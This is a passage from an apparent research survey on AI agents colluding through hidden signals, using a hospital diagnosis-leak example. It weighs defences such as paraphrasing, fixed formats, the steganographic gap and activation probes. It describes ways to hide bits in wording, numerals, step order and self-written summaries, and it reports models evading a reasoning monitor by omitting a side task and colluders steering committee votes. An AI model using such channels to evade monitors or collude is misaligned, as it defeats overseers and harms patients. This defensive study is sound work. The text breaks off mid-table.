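Summaries are especially likely to leave out rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which an agent's software had summarised its history. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. In a separate test, agents had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth about two, although the summarising instructions explicitly asked for constraints. The hospital's ban on revealing the diagnosis is the same sort of rule, so the records agent might lose it if its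 software summarises its history.

A rule can also stay in the text and lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent found that a task lacked a required approval, and another received a rewritten account of this. Some accounts still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. Light summaries weakened or lost 25% of such conditions, and compression through several simulated handoffs weakened or lost 97.2%. Restoring the full condition to damaged accounts cut the share of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A hospital can therefore attach its rules word for word to every summary. This gives the sender no new way to hide a signal, because the hospital wrote the rules.

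Fixed formats give the strongest guarantee researchers have tested. In the incident-routing experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a simple program replaced each message with the one standard string for its route, or with a rejection. A decoder that had recovered the private bit every time was then right 49.95% of the time. The receiver's decision stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons.

Counting the 17 possible strings caps the leak at $\log_2 17 = 4.09$ bits per message. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this kind of cap for agents that may send only certain types of message. Pandey and colleagues get a much lower limit because each incident has one correct route. A correctly routed message is the same whether the private bit is 0 or 1, so only routing errors can reveal anything about it. They prove that the leak is at most twice the error rate when the bit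 is evenly balanced for each route. The sender's error rate was 1.40%, which limits the leak to about 0.028 bits, even if the agents share a secret key. The sender can leak more only by making more routing errors, which are much easier to notice than odd wording.

This limit doesn't directly apply to the booking example, because a form with fields for clinic, urgency and time still lets the agent choose between equally good slots. The hospital would also have to remove that choice, for instance by having the form-filling program always pick the earliest suitable slot.

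*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that if several agents have sensor readings that are independent given the true answer, each agent can send a single probability and the group loses no information it needs. In other cases, such short reports lose some of that information, and the paper measures how much.

An agent can reason less well if it has to fill in a fixed format while it thinks. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with formatted ones for six open-weight models. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 comparisons and rose significantly in four. The paper also tested four commercial models, three of which lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that the accuracy of one of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on harder mathematics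 problems, mostly because its answers ran out of space. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer through a tool call without reasoning first, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

In both papers, most of the loss goes away if the model answers freely and formats the answer afterwards. This suits the hospital well, because the records agent can write freely, a separate program can fill in the form, and only the form goes to the booking agent. The free text stays in the log for the monitor.

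**Writing the report again** from the data removes all of the sender's choices, provided the new author never sees the original. This method also takes the most resources, because the hospital needs a second agent with the same data and ability. If the hospital trusts that agent, it has little need for the first agent's report. Keeping the sender's decision and regenerating only the explanation takes fewer resources, but the decision can still carry a signal.

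### Code, numbers and plans

An appointment offer is easy to rewrite because only a few facts in it have to stay correct. In other messages, a small change to the text can change what the message does.

Code is the clearest case. Language models don't reliably refactor it, which means rewriting it without changing its behaviour. *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports that the best model tested, GPT-4o, had a unit-test pass rate of 80.8%, and that every model introduced errors in behaviour. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 50 papers, found that half of them reported wrong or unreliable code. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones should fail less often, but a hospital would still have to test every rewritten program.

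Fixed rules are safer for part of the job. A program can standardise the code's layout, delete comments and rename internal variables consistently, usually without affecting behaviour. This removes much of the code's equivalent of wording, but it leaves the choice between two equally good algorithms, which no simple rule can settle.

Numbers tend to survive paraphrasing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten abstracts with the originals. At least half of the rewrites from each of the 23 model versions kept every numeral. Readers want numbers preserved, but each digit that the sender can choose freely can carry up to 3.32 bits of a covert message. Bidders in the spectrum auctions signalled with such digits. If the records agent gives an average waiting time as 37.42 minutes where whole minutes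 would do, rounding removes up to 6.6 bits. Rounding a drug dose the same way could be dangerous.

Units are easier, because a conversion table can put equal quantities, such as 0.5 g and 500 mg, into one form without losing any content. A table is better suited to this than a language model. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested a neural fact-checker on correct statements after converting their units, for example from 95 °C to 368.15 K. Its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 36.5%, though training on such conversions raised it to 98.2%. According to the paper, one wrong unit can also reverse the safety profile of a drug candidate, with nothing in the surrounding text to reveal the mistake.

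With plans, the difficulty is that the rewriter has to know whether the steps can go in any order. If five steps can, their order offers $\log_2 5! = 6.9$ bits, and sorting them would remove all of it. Motwani and colleagues point out that an agent may order its steps according to events the rewriter can't observe, so the rewriter can't tell a practical reason from a signal. The hospital could ask the agent to state which steps depend on which, and sort the rest. The agent could then signal through the dependencies it states, but a reviewer could at least check whether those are false.

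### Who does the rewriting

The bound assumes that the rewriter knows nothing about the private fact beyond what the message contains. This assumption fails if the records agent summarises its own messages, because the agent knows the diagnosis. It can use the summary's content, order and wording to add a signal that was not in the original messages, so the entropy of the original content no longer limits what the summary can convey.

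Agents usually write their own summaries, as Salle and colleagues note, and some developers now train them to do it better. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's summaries according to whether the agent goes on to complete the task, and does not score their quality separately. With the same agent doing the coding, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised the agent's success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%. The experiments do not involve hidden signals, but this reward favours any choice of detail that helps the agent later, whether or not a monitor would understand the choice.

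Summaries written by the receiver don't do much to block covert signals either. The booking agent reads the original message before it summarises its history, so it can work out the diagnosis and put it in the summary, and even a very short summary has room for that one bit.

The hospital therefore needs a rewriter that isn't part of the collusion and can't see the patient record. It should also ignore any instructions in the message it rewrites. A fresh copy of the records agent's model is a poor choice. If that model tends to offer morning slots to patients with the diagnosis, a copy that sees the record may do the same when it rewrites the offer. Keeping the record from the copy prevents this, but the copy could still share patterns of wording with the sender. A model from another developer is a safer choice, though not a guaranteed one.

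A rewriter that is simple enough to trust may not understand the text, so it could damage the facts or copy the passages it doesn't understand word for word. Salle and colleagues tested a related situation by having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for stronger agents that were reproducing research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain the difference. If so, the hospital faces a trade-off, because the rewriter that preserves the most useful detail may also be the most similar to the suspected agent.

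*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) tested local rewriting of agents' outgoing email and found similar errors. The system sometimes left out a required detail, generalised too much or kept something unsafe. Local rewriting alone was cheapest, but it leaked more than rewriting followed by a final check, especially when the requester was trying to extract information.

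The hospital shouldn't give that final check to the sender, the records agent. If the agent can reject a paraphrase and ask for another, it regains some control over the wording, and each decision to accept or reject can carry up to one bit. A separate checker that compares the facts in the original and the paraphrase avoids this.

The objection is weak for a booking, because a program can copy a clinic, a date and a level of urgency into a form without understanding language, and the hospital can inspect every line of the program. The objection is strongest for messages that are too technical for a trusted rewriter and too varied for a form, such as a large code change or a treatment plan with many conditions. For these, the hospital has to choose between using a capable rewriter it can't fully trust and letting the message through much as the sender wrote it.

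## Experiments that paraphrase model output

The bound from content entropy assumes an ideal paraphraser. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested real ones. They hid random bits in language models' answers, had another model paraphrase the answers, and measured how much of the hidden information survived. The models they used are long out of date, but later researchers still cite the result and build on the method.

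Roger and Greenblatt worried mainly about a model that signals to itself. Language models solve hard problems better when they first write out their reasoning in what is often called a scratchpad, which a monitor can read. A model could write some of its steps there in a hidden form and use them later in the same text. Researchers call this encoded reasoning.

To show that a model can hide a reasoning step in its text, one experiment trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2,000 examples to give opinions that matched a user's politics. The model had to work out the user's politics first, and it learned to write that step in a form readers wouldn't notice. It then agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model trained to answer straight away. A control model that wrote similar text unconnected to that reasoning step did no better than the model that answered straight away, so the gain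 came from the hidden step. In two of six runs, however, the model didn't learn to use the hidden step accurately.

### Bits that survive a paraphraser

For the main experiment, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to do the hiding. The programs could call language models as often as they liked, so they were probably better at it than any model of 2023 would have been by itself. The test had four steps:

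1. A program answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. Another model paraphrases the answer, with instructions to keep the meaning.
3. A matching decoder tries to recover the bits from the paraphrase.
4. GPT-4 compares the original and the paraphrase with a reference answer, to check that neither the hiding nor the paraphrasing has spoiled the text.

The questions were 256 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT. For the maths problems, only the quality of the written working counted. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased them. The paraphraser was deliberately the weaker model, because a model that can read a hidden message may also preserve it. One version of the paraphraser saw only the answer, while another also saw the question and kept only the parts of the answer relevant to it.

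Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all methods got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, and only those that damaged the answers most exceeded 1 bit. Roger and Greenblatt derive their headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte from these results and the average answer length, which was roughly 750 to 1,300 characters. The text could in principle carry far more, since AlpacaEval answers from Llama 2 7B, a small model that wrote some of the answers, averaged 783 bits of entropy each.

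Paraphrasing hardly affected the maths answers, but it lowered the quality score on AlpacaEval by 8%. When the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, saw the maths question, its output kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so it wasn't just solving the problem again. Paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost at October 2023 prices. It added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

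### How good the estimate is

To measure capacity directly, Roger and Greenblatt would have needed a very large number of trials. They instead counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message, and assumed that the rest of the time it learned nothing. If the message has $n$ bits and arrives intact with frequency $f$, and $H(f)$ is the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome, this gives

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

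For a 4-bit message that arrives intact half the time, $C$ is 1.05 bits. For long messages it is close to $fn$.

An average of 2 bits can therefore come from rare but large leaks. Some of the methods used 30-bit messages, and by this formula a 30-bit message that arrives intact 8% of the time counts as 2.0 bits. A hospital might care more about the 8% chance that a whole message gets through than about the average.

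The formula's estimate can also be far too low, because it leaves out the information in messages that arrive with a few errors. Suppose each of 30 bits independently arrives correctly 90% of the time. The whole message is then intact only 4% of the time. The formula gives 1.0 bit, but the true capacity is 15.9 bits. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their estimate errs on the low side. They tried two other approximations and got similar results, so an error this large is unlikely for the methods they tested. A new method would need the same check.

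A paraphraser has particular trouble with signals that are easy to spot but that it sometimes misses. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver each notice an $n$-bit message with probability $q$, independently. The message gets through if the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so about

$$nq(1-q)$$

bits arrive on average. With 30 bits and $q = 0.5$, that is 7.5 bits. Even a paraphraser that notices 90% of such messages lets 2.7 bits through.

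Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second defence, in which GPT-3.5 scored how suspicious each answer looked and penalised the suspicious ones. This ruled out the most blatant methods. But a program that checked its answers with GPT-3.5 and replaced those that failed still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser without being penalised. The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte depends on both defences, so a hospital that only paraphrased could face a larger leak.

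### Three bits per kilobyte in a long transcript

A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters of English, or 250 tokens, so 3 bits per kilobyte is about one bit every 55 words. The table extends this rate to longer texts. The last column shows how the total would grow under the square-root law if agents could hide at most 3 bits in the first kilobyte without being noticed.

| Length of text | Kilobytes | Bits at a steady rate | Bits under the square-root law |
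|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 tokens | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| 100,000 tokens | 400 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 800,000 tokens | 3,200 | 9,600 | 170 |

At a steady rate, a transcript of 100,000 tokens could carry about 150 characters of ordinary text. Roger and Greenblatt measured capacity with a check for odd-looking answers but no other statistical test for hidden signals, so the steady rate applies if nobody tests the messages statistically or if the agents match the innocent baseline exactly. A monitor with a good baseline and a linked log could reduce the total towards the values in the last column.

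The extrapolation also assumes that a long transcript behaves like many short answers. Roger and Greenblatt tested only one set of instructions and one set of maths problems. They warn that code and scientific papers, which make up much of what agents write, may be harder to paraphrase.

They conclude that such a low rate would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. A model that reasons in secret needs each hidden step before it can take the next, and paraphrasing each stretch of text before the model continues limits how much information passes between steps. But when two agents signal to each other, the booking agent doesn't have to calculate anything with the hidden bits, so it can collect them over a whole conversation. A secret as small as the diagnosis would fit into one short answer.

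### When the paraphraser moves second

Roger and Greenblatt assume that the paraphraser "plays second", meaning that a developer first finishes training the model that may be hiding something and then trains a paraphraser to counter it, so the model has no chance to respond. They therefore excluded every method that would fail once the paraphraser was trained against it, such as text designed to trick the paraphraser. However, their result relies on this second training step, which they never carried out. An untrained paraphraser might let more through if a sender exploited its particular weaknesses.

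The order is also easy to reverse, so that the agents adapt to the paraphraser. If a developer rewards a model for good results while a fixed paraphraser rewrites its messages, training will favour whatever survives the rewriting. An agent with long-term memory could adapt without further training if it learns how its messages read after paraphrasing. The hospital also doesn't control when the outside company updates the booking agent. To remain the last to adapt, it would have to test and perhaps retrain its paraphraser after each update to either agent.

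Acting after the model helps the hospital most if it knows what to look for. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that signals carried by content choices survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in the wording, and that a paraphraser told which feature to make uniform removes much more of the signal. Ordinary paraphrasing is appealing because nobody needs to find the signal first, so the paraphraser has no such instruction.

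Roger and Greenblatt warn that paraphrasing could damage the text more if the sender becomes much more capable than any trusted paraphraser. In their 2023 experiments, the sender and paraphraser were only one generation apart. They suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do. The sender would then share the burden with the paraphraser, because it would have to write in a way that a weaker model can follow.

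### Watermarks in longer texts

Measurements on text watermarks show that paraphrasing can weaken a signal without removing it. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words, which software adds so that a detector with the right key can recognise the text later. Watermarks aren't covert signals between agents, but paraphrasing is an obstacle to both.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive paraphrasing in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Paraphrasing by people or language models weakened the watermark but tended to leave fragments of the original wording. After thorough paraphrasing by people, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to recognise the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

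Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect because the extra matches grow in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with its square root, as in the noisy channels discussed earlier. Suppose half of all words match the key by chance, while 70% of the words in a watermarked text do. In a text of $T$ words, the watermark adds $0.2T$ matches on average, and the count typically varies by chance by about $0.5\sqrt{T}$. For a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the extra matches must be 4.26 times the chance variation, which takes about 114 words. If paraphrasing lowers the share of matches to 55%, removing three-quarters of the bias, the detector needs 16 times as much text, or about 1,820 words.

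Roger and Greenblatt's methods for hiding information included two watermarking techniques that other researchers had extended to carry several bits. After paraphrasing, these carried less than about 1 bit per answer. But an answer of 1,300 characters has only about 325 tokens, and the watermark detector needed 800, so a low score on answers this short doesn't mean that the signal has gone.

A watermark detector usually has to recover only one bit, whether the text has a watermark, but its false-positive rate must be very low because a positive result can lead to an accusation. The booking agent could accept a much higher error rate. If evidence builds up evenly across tokens, a detector with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% would need about 480 tokens where the stricter watermark detector needs 800. The comparison also depends on the paraphraser leaving some of the original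 wording in place, because a longer text can't restore a bias that is completely gone.

### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

In the experiments above, researchers put a signal into the text and then tried to remove it. Roger's 2025 post *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* instead describes a test of whether a real reasoning model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already using such a signal.

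The obvious test would be to paraphrase the scratchpad while the model is working and see whether its answers get worse. But this can distract a model even if it isn't hiding anything. In an exploratory trial, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%. Roger therefore compared two newly trained models instead:

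1. The early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied 10,000 scratchpads in which it had solved maths problems correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, following rules that standardised the style.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the later training that teaches it to reason at length.)
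4. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

The copy trained on paraphrased scratchpads scored almost the same as the copy trained on the originals. It should have done worse if the original wording had held useful hidden steps. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but the choice of scratchpads again made little difference. A second paraphrasing method, which handled the text in pieces and gave a less consistent style, led to slightly worse results.

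Roger also deleted words at random, which should break a fragile code. Accuracy fell slightly with 5% of the words missing and much more with 20% missing, but the drop was about the same for the original scratchpads and the paraphrases. If only the originals had held a fragile code, deleting words from them should have lowered accuracy more. The drop could simply come from training a model on broken sentences, and Roger calls the result ambiguous.

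The reasoning itself clearly mattered. Models trained with empty scratchpads did poorly. So did models that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which had extra text to process but no reasoning.

### How much the comparison can rule out

A small gap between the two copies limits the benefit of encoded reasoning only if the paraphraser removed much of the code. In the discussion under the post, Roger guessed that it had broken at least 20% of the link between wording and hidden meaning. If so, the benefit could be at most about five times the gap, or 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for reasoning as a whole. If the paraphraser had broken only 2% of the link, the same gap would allow a benefit of 70 points, and the test would set no useful limit.

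Anwar and colleagues point out other ways the test can go wrong. The base model might not learn the code from the scratchpads it receives, so both copies would score the same even though the original model used the code. The test can also suggest a code where there is none, if the paraphraser drops a genuine reasoning step or produces text that is harder to learn from, because either could create a gap between the two copies' scores.

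A more basic limit is that the test detects only hidden information that helps to solve maths problems. If a model had encoded a patient's diagnosis in the wording of its scratchpad, paraphrasing would have removed it without changing the maths score. The result is therefore very weak evidence about what the model could covertly pass to another agent, although it is good evidence about how that one model solved maths problems.

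Anthropic repeated the comparison in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 9,000 maths transcripts from an earlier version of that model. The two copies again performed very similarly. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the results, gives accuracies of about 86.4% to 86.6% for the original and paraphrased scratchpads, and 16.3% for empty ones. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses on maths tasks. It expected the same of the final version, because encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually and most of the training was already done.

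The scratchpad may still omit information that would be useful to a monitor. In a separate test, Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task while a monitor read its reasoning. The model succeeded without detection in roughly 4–5% of attempts, more than any earlier Claude model. Its advantage came from keeping the side task out of the scratchpad, and a paraphraser can't reveal reasoning that the model didn't write down.

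*NEST* (February 2026) reported that frontier models could manage only the simplest kinds of hidden reasoning, in toy counting tasks, but were improving. Newer models may do better, but neither of two later system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, lists the paraphrase comparison among its tests. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks it among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These observations make it less safe to rely on results from early 2026, though neither shows that the models hide anything.

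### Detecting a signal without an innocent baseline

Statistical tests for hidden signals need a baseline of innocent examples. Anwar and colleagues argue that finding one for language models' reasoning is circular, because a monitor would already have to know which examples are innocent. Examples from another model may not help, because normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training methods. Strange wording is also an unreliable sign of a hidden signal, since it may be a harmless side effect of training, and a hidden signal can look entirely normal.

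They propose looking at what a message lets its readers do. A hidden message should help the receiver more than it helps a trusted agent that is just as capable but doesn't know the code. The monitor chooses a task and a score, and measures each agent's gain from seeing the message:

$$I = \text{score with the message} - \text{score without it}$$

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, where $R$ stands for the receiver and $T$ for the trusted agent:

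$$\Delta = I_R - I_T, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_R} = 1 - \frac{I_T}{I_R}$$

The normalised version $\tilde{\Delta}$ is the share of the receiver's gain that the trusted agent misses. Suppose the hospital asks both agents to guess the diagnosis, and each is right half the time without a message. With the records agent's message, the booking agent is right 80% of the time and the trusted agent 60%. The gains are 30 and 10 points, so the gap is 20 points, and the normalised gap is 20/30, or about 0.67.

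If the booking agent guesses honestly, this approach could catch the records agent whose slots are evenly split but match the diagnosis. No test of the messages alone can expose that agent. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, and even a long message produces none if its content is useless.

The monitor must be able to show both agents the same message and score their responses somewhere safe. The hidden information must also affect the chosen task soon enough for the monitor to detect the effect. For example, if the booking agent stores the diagnosis for use next year, a test of today's bookings will miss it.

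### Tests of the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on signals they had created, because the models they used had only a basic ability to hide information. In the first test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for maths, general knowledge and coin-tracking problems. The receiver saw the original, while the trusted agent saw a copy with some words in cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all were.

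With a weaker trusted agent, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because a weaker model gains more from reading another model's reasoning. A mismatch in ability can therefore hide a signal. It can also cause a false alarm if the trusted agent fails to follow reasoning that isn't hidden. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several trusted agents, since a gap that persists even with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden signal.

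The second test used models trained to reason in private vocabularies of different sizes. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver had the largest vocabulary and the trusted agent had none, and close to zero when both agents were the same model. The number of code words the trusted agent lacked didn't fully determine the gap, which was 0.29 in one pairing and 0.70 in another even though the trusted agent lacked two code words in both.

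The third test used GPT-4.1, trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in cipher. The readers had to extract a secret from that reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was smaller when the trusted agent was based on GPT-4.1 rather than the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models share patterns that help them decode each other's output. A hospital might therefore want one of its trusted readers to be a model closely related to the suspicious agent, even though that model would be a poor choice as a paraphraser.

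The result can depend on the choice of task. In one test, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when readers had to solve the maths problem, because they could still read the numbers, but it rose sharply when they had to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. Testing only the maths task would not have shown whether the cipher hid other information.

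The gap also measures only hidden signals, so it can be zero when information leaks openly. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from the summary. In the training data, applicants of one nationality were always rejected and those of another were always accepted. The model couldn't mention nationality, so it learned to describe the first group in a negative tone and the second in a positive one. An untrained model could read the tone just as well, and both predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time. Similarly, if the records agent's tone made the diagnosis obvious to anyone, it would break the hospital's rule, but the gap would be zero. The hospital should therefore look at the trusted agent's gain as well as the gap.

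### Paraphrasing to reveal a signal

A paraphraser can shrink the gap either by taking information away from the receiver, as in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, or by making the information readable to the trusted agent. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to do the second, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for changing the receiver's answer. It learned to turn the private vocabulary into plain language and nearly eliminated the gap, while the receiver kept its gain. A comparison paraphraser with no reward for reducing the gap didn't do this.

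The paraphraser here was developed in response to an existing code, and it worked well, but under favourable conditions. The code was simple, the receiver was available for training, and the researchers knew which task the code helped with. A trusted agent with more time to think could also close part of the gap without a paraphraser, because it worked out the code more often.

A paraphraser of this kind should be applied only to the text the monitor reads. If it also rewrote the messages passed between the agents, the booking agent would receive the diagnosis in plain words. The hospital could run it on a copy of each message and keep the original in the log, in case the translation is wrong.

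Lossy logging can distort the measurement. Suppose the booking agent read the full message, but the trusted agent gets only a log summary that omits how urgent the appointment is. The booking agent will then do better on any task that depends on urgency, and the gap will look like a hidden signal. To avoid this, both agents need the message exactly as the receiver got it. A log that keeps only the original message can include too much, because the booking agent may do better in the test because of wording that the paraphraser removed before delivery. To measure what got through, the hospital also has to store the delivered version.

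Weak signals take many messages to detect. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 60%, chance would typically move the measured gap by about 6 points over 100 messages, so a 20-point gap would stand out. If the message raised the booking agent's accuracy only from 50% to 51%, the hospital would need around 20,000 messages to distinguish the gap from chance with reasonable confidence.

A receiver that recognises the test can also pretend not to understand the message. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than it seems, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would stand out. To avoid this, it would have to do about as well as the trusted agent without knowing how well that agent does. That argument is weaker for the diagnosis, because the booking agent has no legitimate reason to know it, so an innocent agent would also guess at random.

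## How small a signal collusion needs

Paraphrasing, fixed formats and noise all reduce how many bits two agents can pass covertly, but rarely to zero. The usual argument for accepting the remaining leak is that it does little harm. If a channel carries at most $C$ bits per message, $n$ messages can leak at most $nC$ bits. If a patient record contains 100,000 bits and the hospital limits the leak to one bit per booking, the outside company would need 100,000 bookings to reconstruct a single record. Lampson's advice to limit the capacity of a channel that cannot be closed rests on this reasoning.

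Schroeder de Witt accepts the limit on how many bits can leak but rejects the inference that a small leak does little harm. An ordinary program leaks data without regard to the damage each part would do, but an agent that understands the record can use the whole channel to send the most damaging fact. The hospital's limit still holds, since only 0.001% of the record gets out, but that is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

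The receiver has to know what the bit refers to. According to Schroeder de Witt, the agents' shared knowledge of the world can settle this without any communication. They can rely on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without talking because each expects the other to find it obvious. If both agents can see that the diagnosis is the most damaging fact in the record, the message only has to be "yes" or "no". A bit can also select a joint action. Two pricing agents that both know how to charge high or low prices need only one bit to switch between the two plans.

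Information theory has always allowed for this kind of data compression, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that the communication theory isn't new. Schroeder de Witt also notes that some security researchers already weight leaks by their value to an attacker. The difference here is that the agents themselves choose what to keep, and they choose it for its consequences. The paper calls the resulting difficulty the strategic confinement problem. Its argument is theoretical, and it includes no experiments.

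### When a limit on bits does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, an argument from capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three things is true:

- The sender isn't strategic, so it won't pick out the most damaging fact.
- The agents don't share enough knowledge or conventions to settle on a damaging fact together.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

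Ordinary limits often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with Gligor's archive of satellite images. The diagnosis is much harder to protect, because its entropy is at most 1 bit.

Getting below the entropy isn't enough to make the leak harmless, because partial information still improves a guess. For an evenly balanced diagnosis, the best accuracy $a$ that a leak of $I$ bits allows satisfies $1 - H(a) = I$:

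| Leak per patient (bits) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 52% |

Cutting the leak by 99%, from 1 bit to 0.01, reduces the booking agent's advantage over guessing from 50 percentage points to 6. Capacity limits therefore reduce harm in this range, though harm falls more slowly than the leak does. Schroeder de Witt warns that a limit may leave the worst case unchanged. That warning applies as long as the agents can still pass about one reliable bit in the time available.

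A limit per patient can also hide how much the agents could do with the total. A limit of 0.01 bits per patient allows 100 bits across 10,000 patients. Agents that could pool this capacity might use it on the few patients whose diagnoses would do the most damage, such as well-known politicians.

### Noise, conventions and visible actions

The strength of the argument depends on how many messages it takes to send one bit reliably. When the channel flips 45% of answers, the five messages of one booking are too few to convey the diagnosis reliably. This comes close to meeting the third condition, but the noise does not give the same protection to a secret that stays useful for months.

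The agents also need a shared convention. Motwani and colleagues tested how often GPT-4, released in 2023, made the same choice as a copy of itself without conferring. The copies agreed on a simple scheme for encoding information about 56% of the time, on a complex scheme about 16% of the time, and on program code for an encoding scheme about 22% of the time. They cite an earlier figure of about 50% for picking the same whole number. In a separate test with an overseer reading the messages, GPT-4 agents coordinated without the overseer noticing about 26% of the time.

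These rates are out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old and scored well above the weaker models in the same tests. At the time, Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk, but that capabilities were rising fast. Schroeder de Witt cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. How well they do so seems to depend on what they share and how often they interact.

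Repeating a message helps against noise but not against a mismatched convention. Suppose two agents share a convention 56% of the time, and otherwise the receiver has an even chance of interpreting the message correctly. The receiver will then be right 78% of the time. But a receiver that has the convention backwards will misread the first message and the next hundred in the same way. The agents can correct this only if the receiver learns from some later event that it was wrong.

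Agents of different kinds may never find a common convention. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired language-model agents with Q-learning agents, which are simple programs that learn by trial and error. The pairs failed to sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds. The Q-learning agents couldn't interpret the price patterns through which the language models tried to cooperate. This gives only modest support for using agents from different developers, because two language models, both trained on large amounts of human writing, have much more in common than a language model and a Q-learning agent.

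A convention that is obvious to both agents may also be obvious to a monitor running a similar model. Schroeder de Witt counters that training can produce many equally good conventions, and that an outsider who can't repeat the training generally can't predict which one the agents have learned. This argument is persuasive for agents trained together, but less so for agents that have never interacted, such as a hospital's records agent and an outside company's booking agent, because they would have to rely on what seems obvious to both.

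The hospital could instead watch what the agents do with the information. If the booking agent starts sending patients with the diagnosis to a more expensive clinic, the bookings will show it, however well the agents hid the message. The steganographic gap applies the same idea in a controlled test. But Schroeder de Witt points out that watching for effects helps only if they appear in time to prevent the harm. If the outside company sold the diagnosis to an insurer, the consequences might appear years later in records the hospital never sees.

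A monitor can also pose as a colluding agent to see whether another agent responds. Schroeder de Witt notes that this stops working once the agents can authenticate each other.

### What a monitor can see before the vote

When collusion leaves almost no trace in the messages, a monitor might still find evidence inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) compared probes with monitors that read only text in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*

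The agents, all copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, sat on simulated committees of three to eight members. The members discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. In 1,000 of the runs, one or more members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the target without anyone noticing. Multiple colluders could also write to each other privately. In 41% of these attempts, every colluder voted for the target.

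The monitors saw the public messages but not the instructions or the private messages. The private channel is an extreme case of log loss, since the colluders read every message in it and the monitors read none. The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Published type of probe | 6% |
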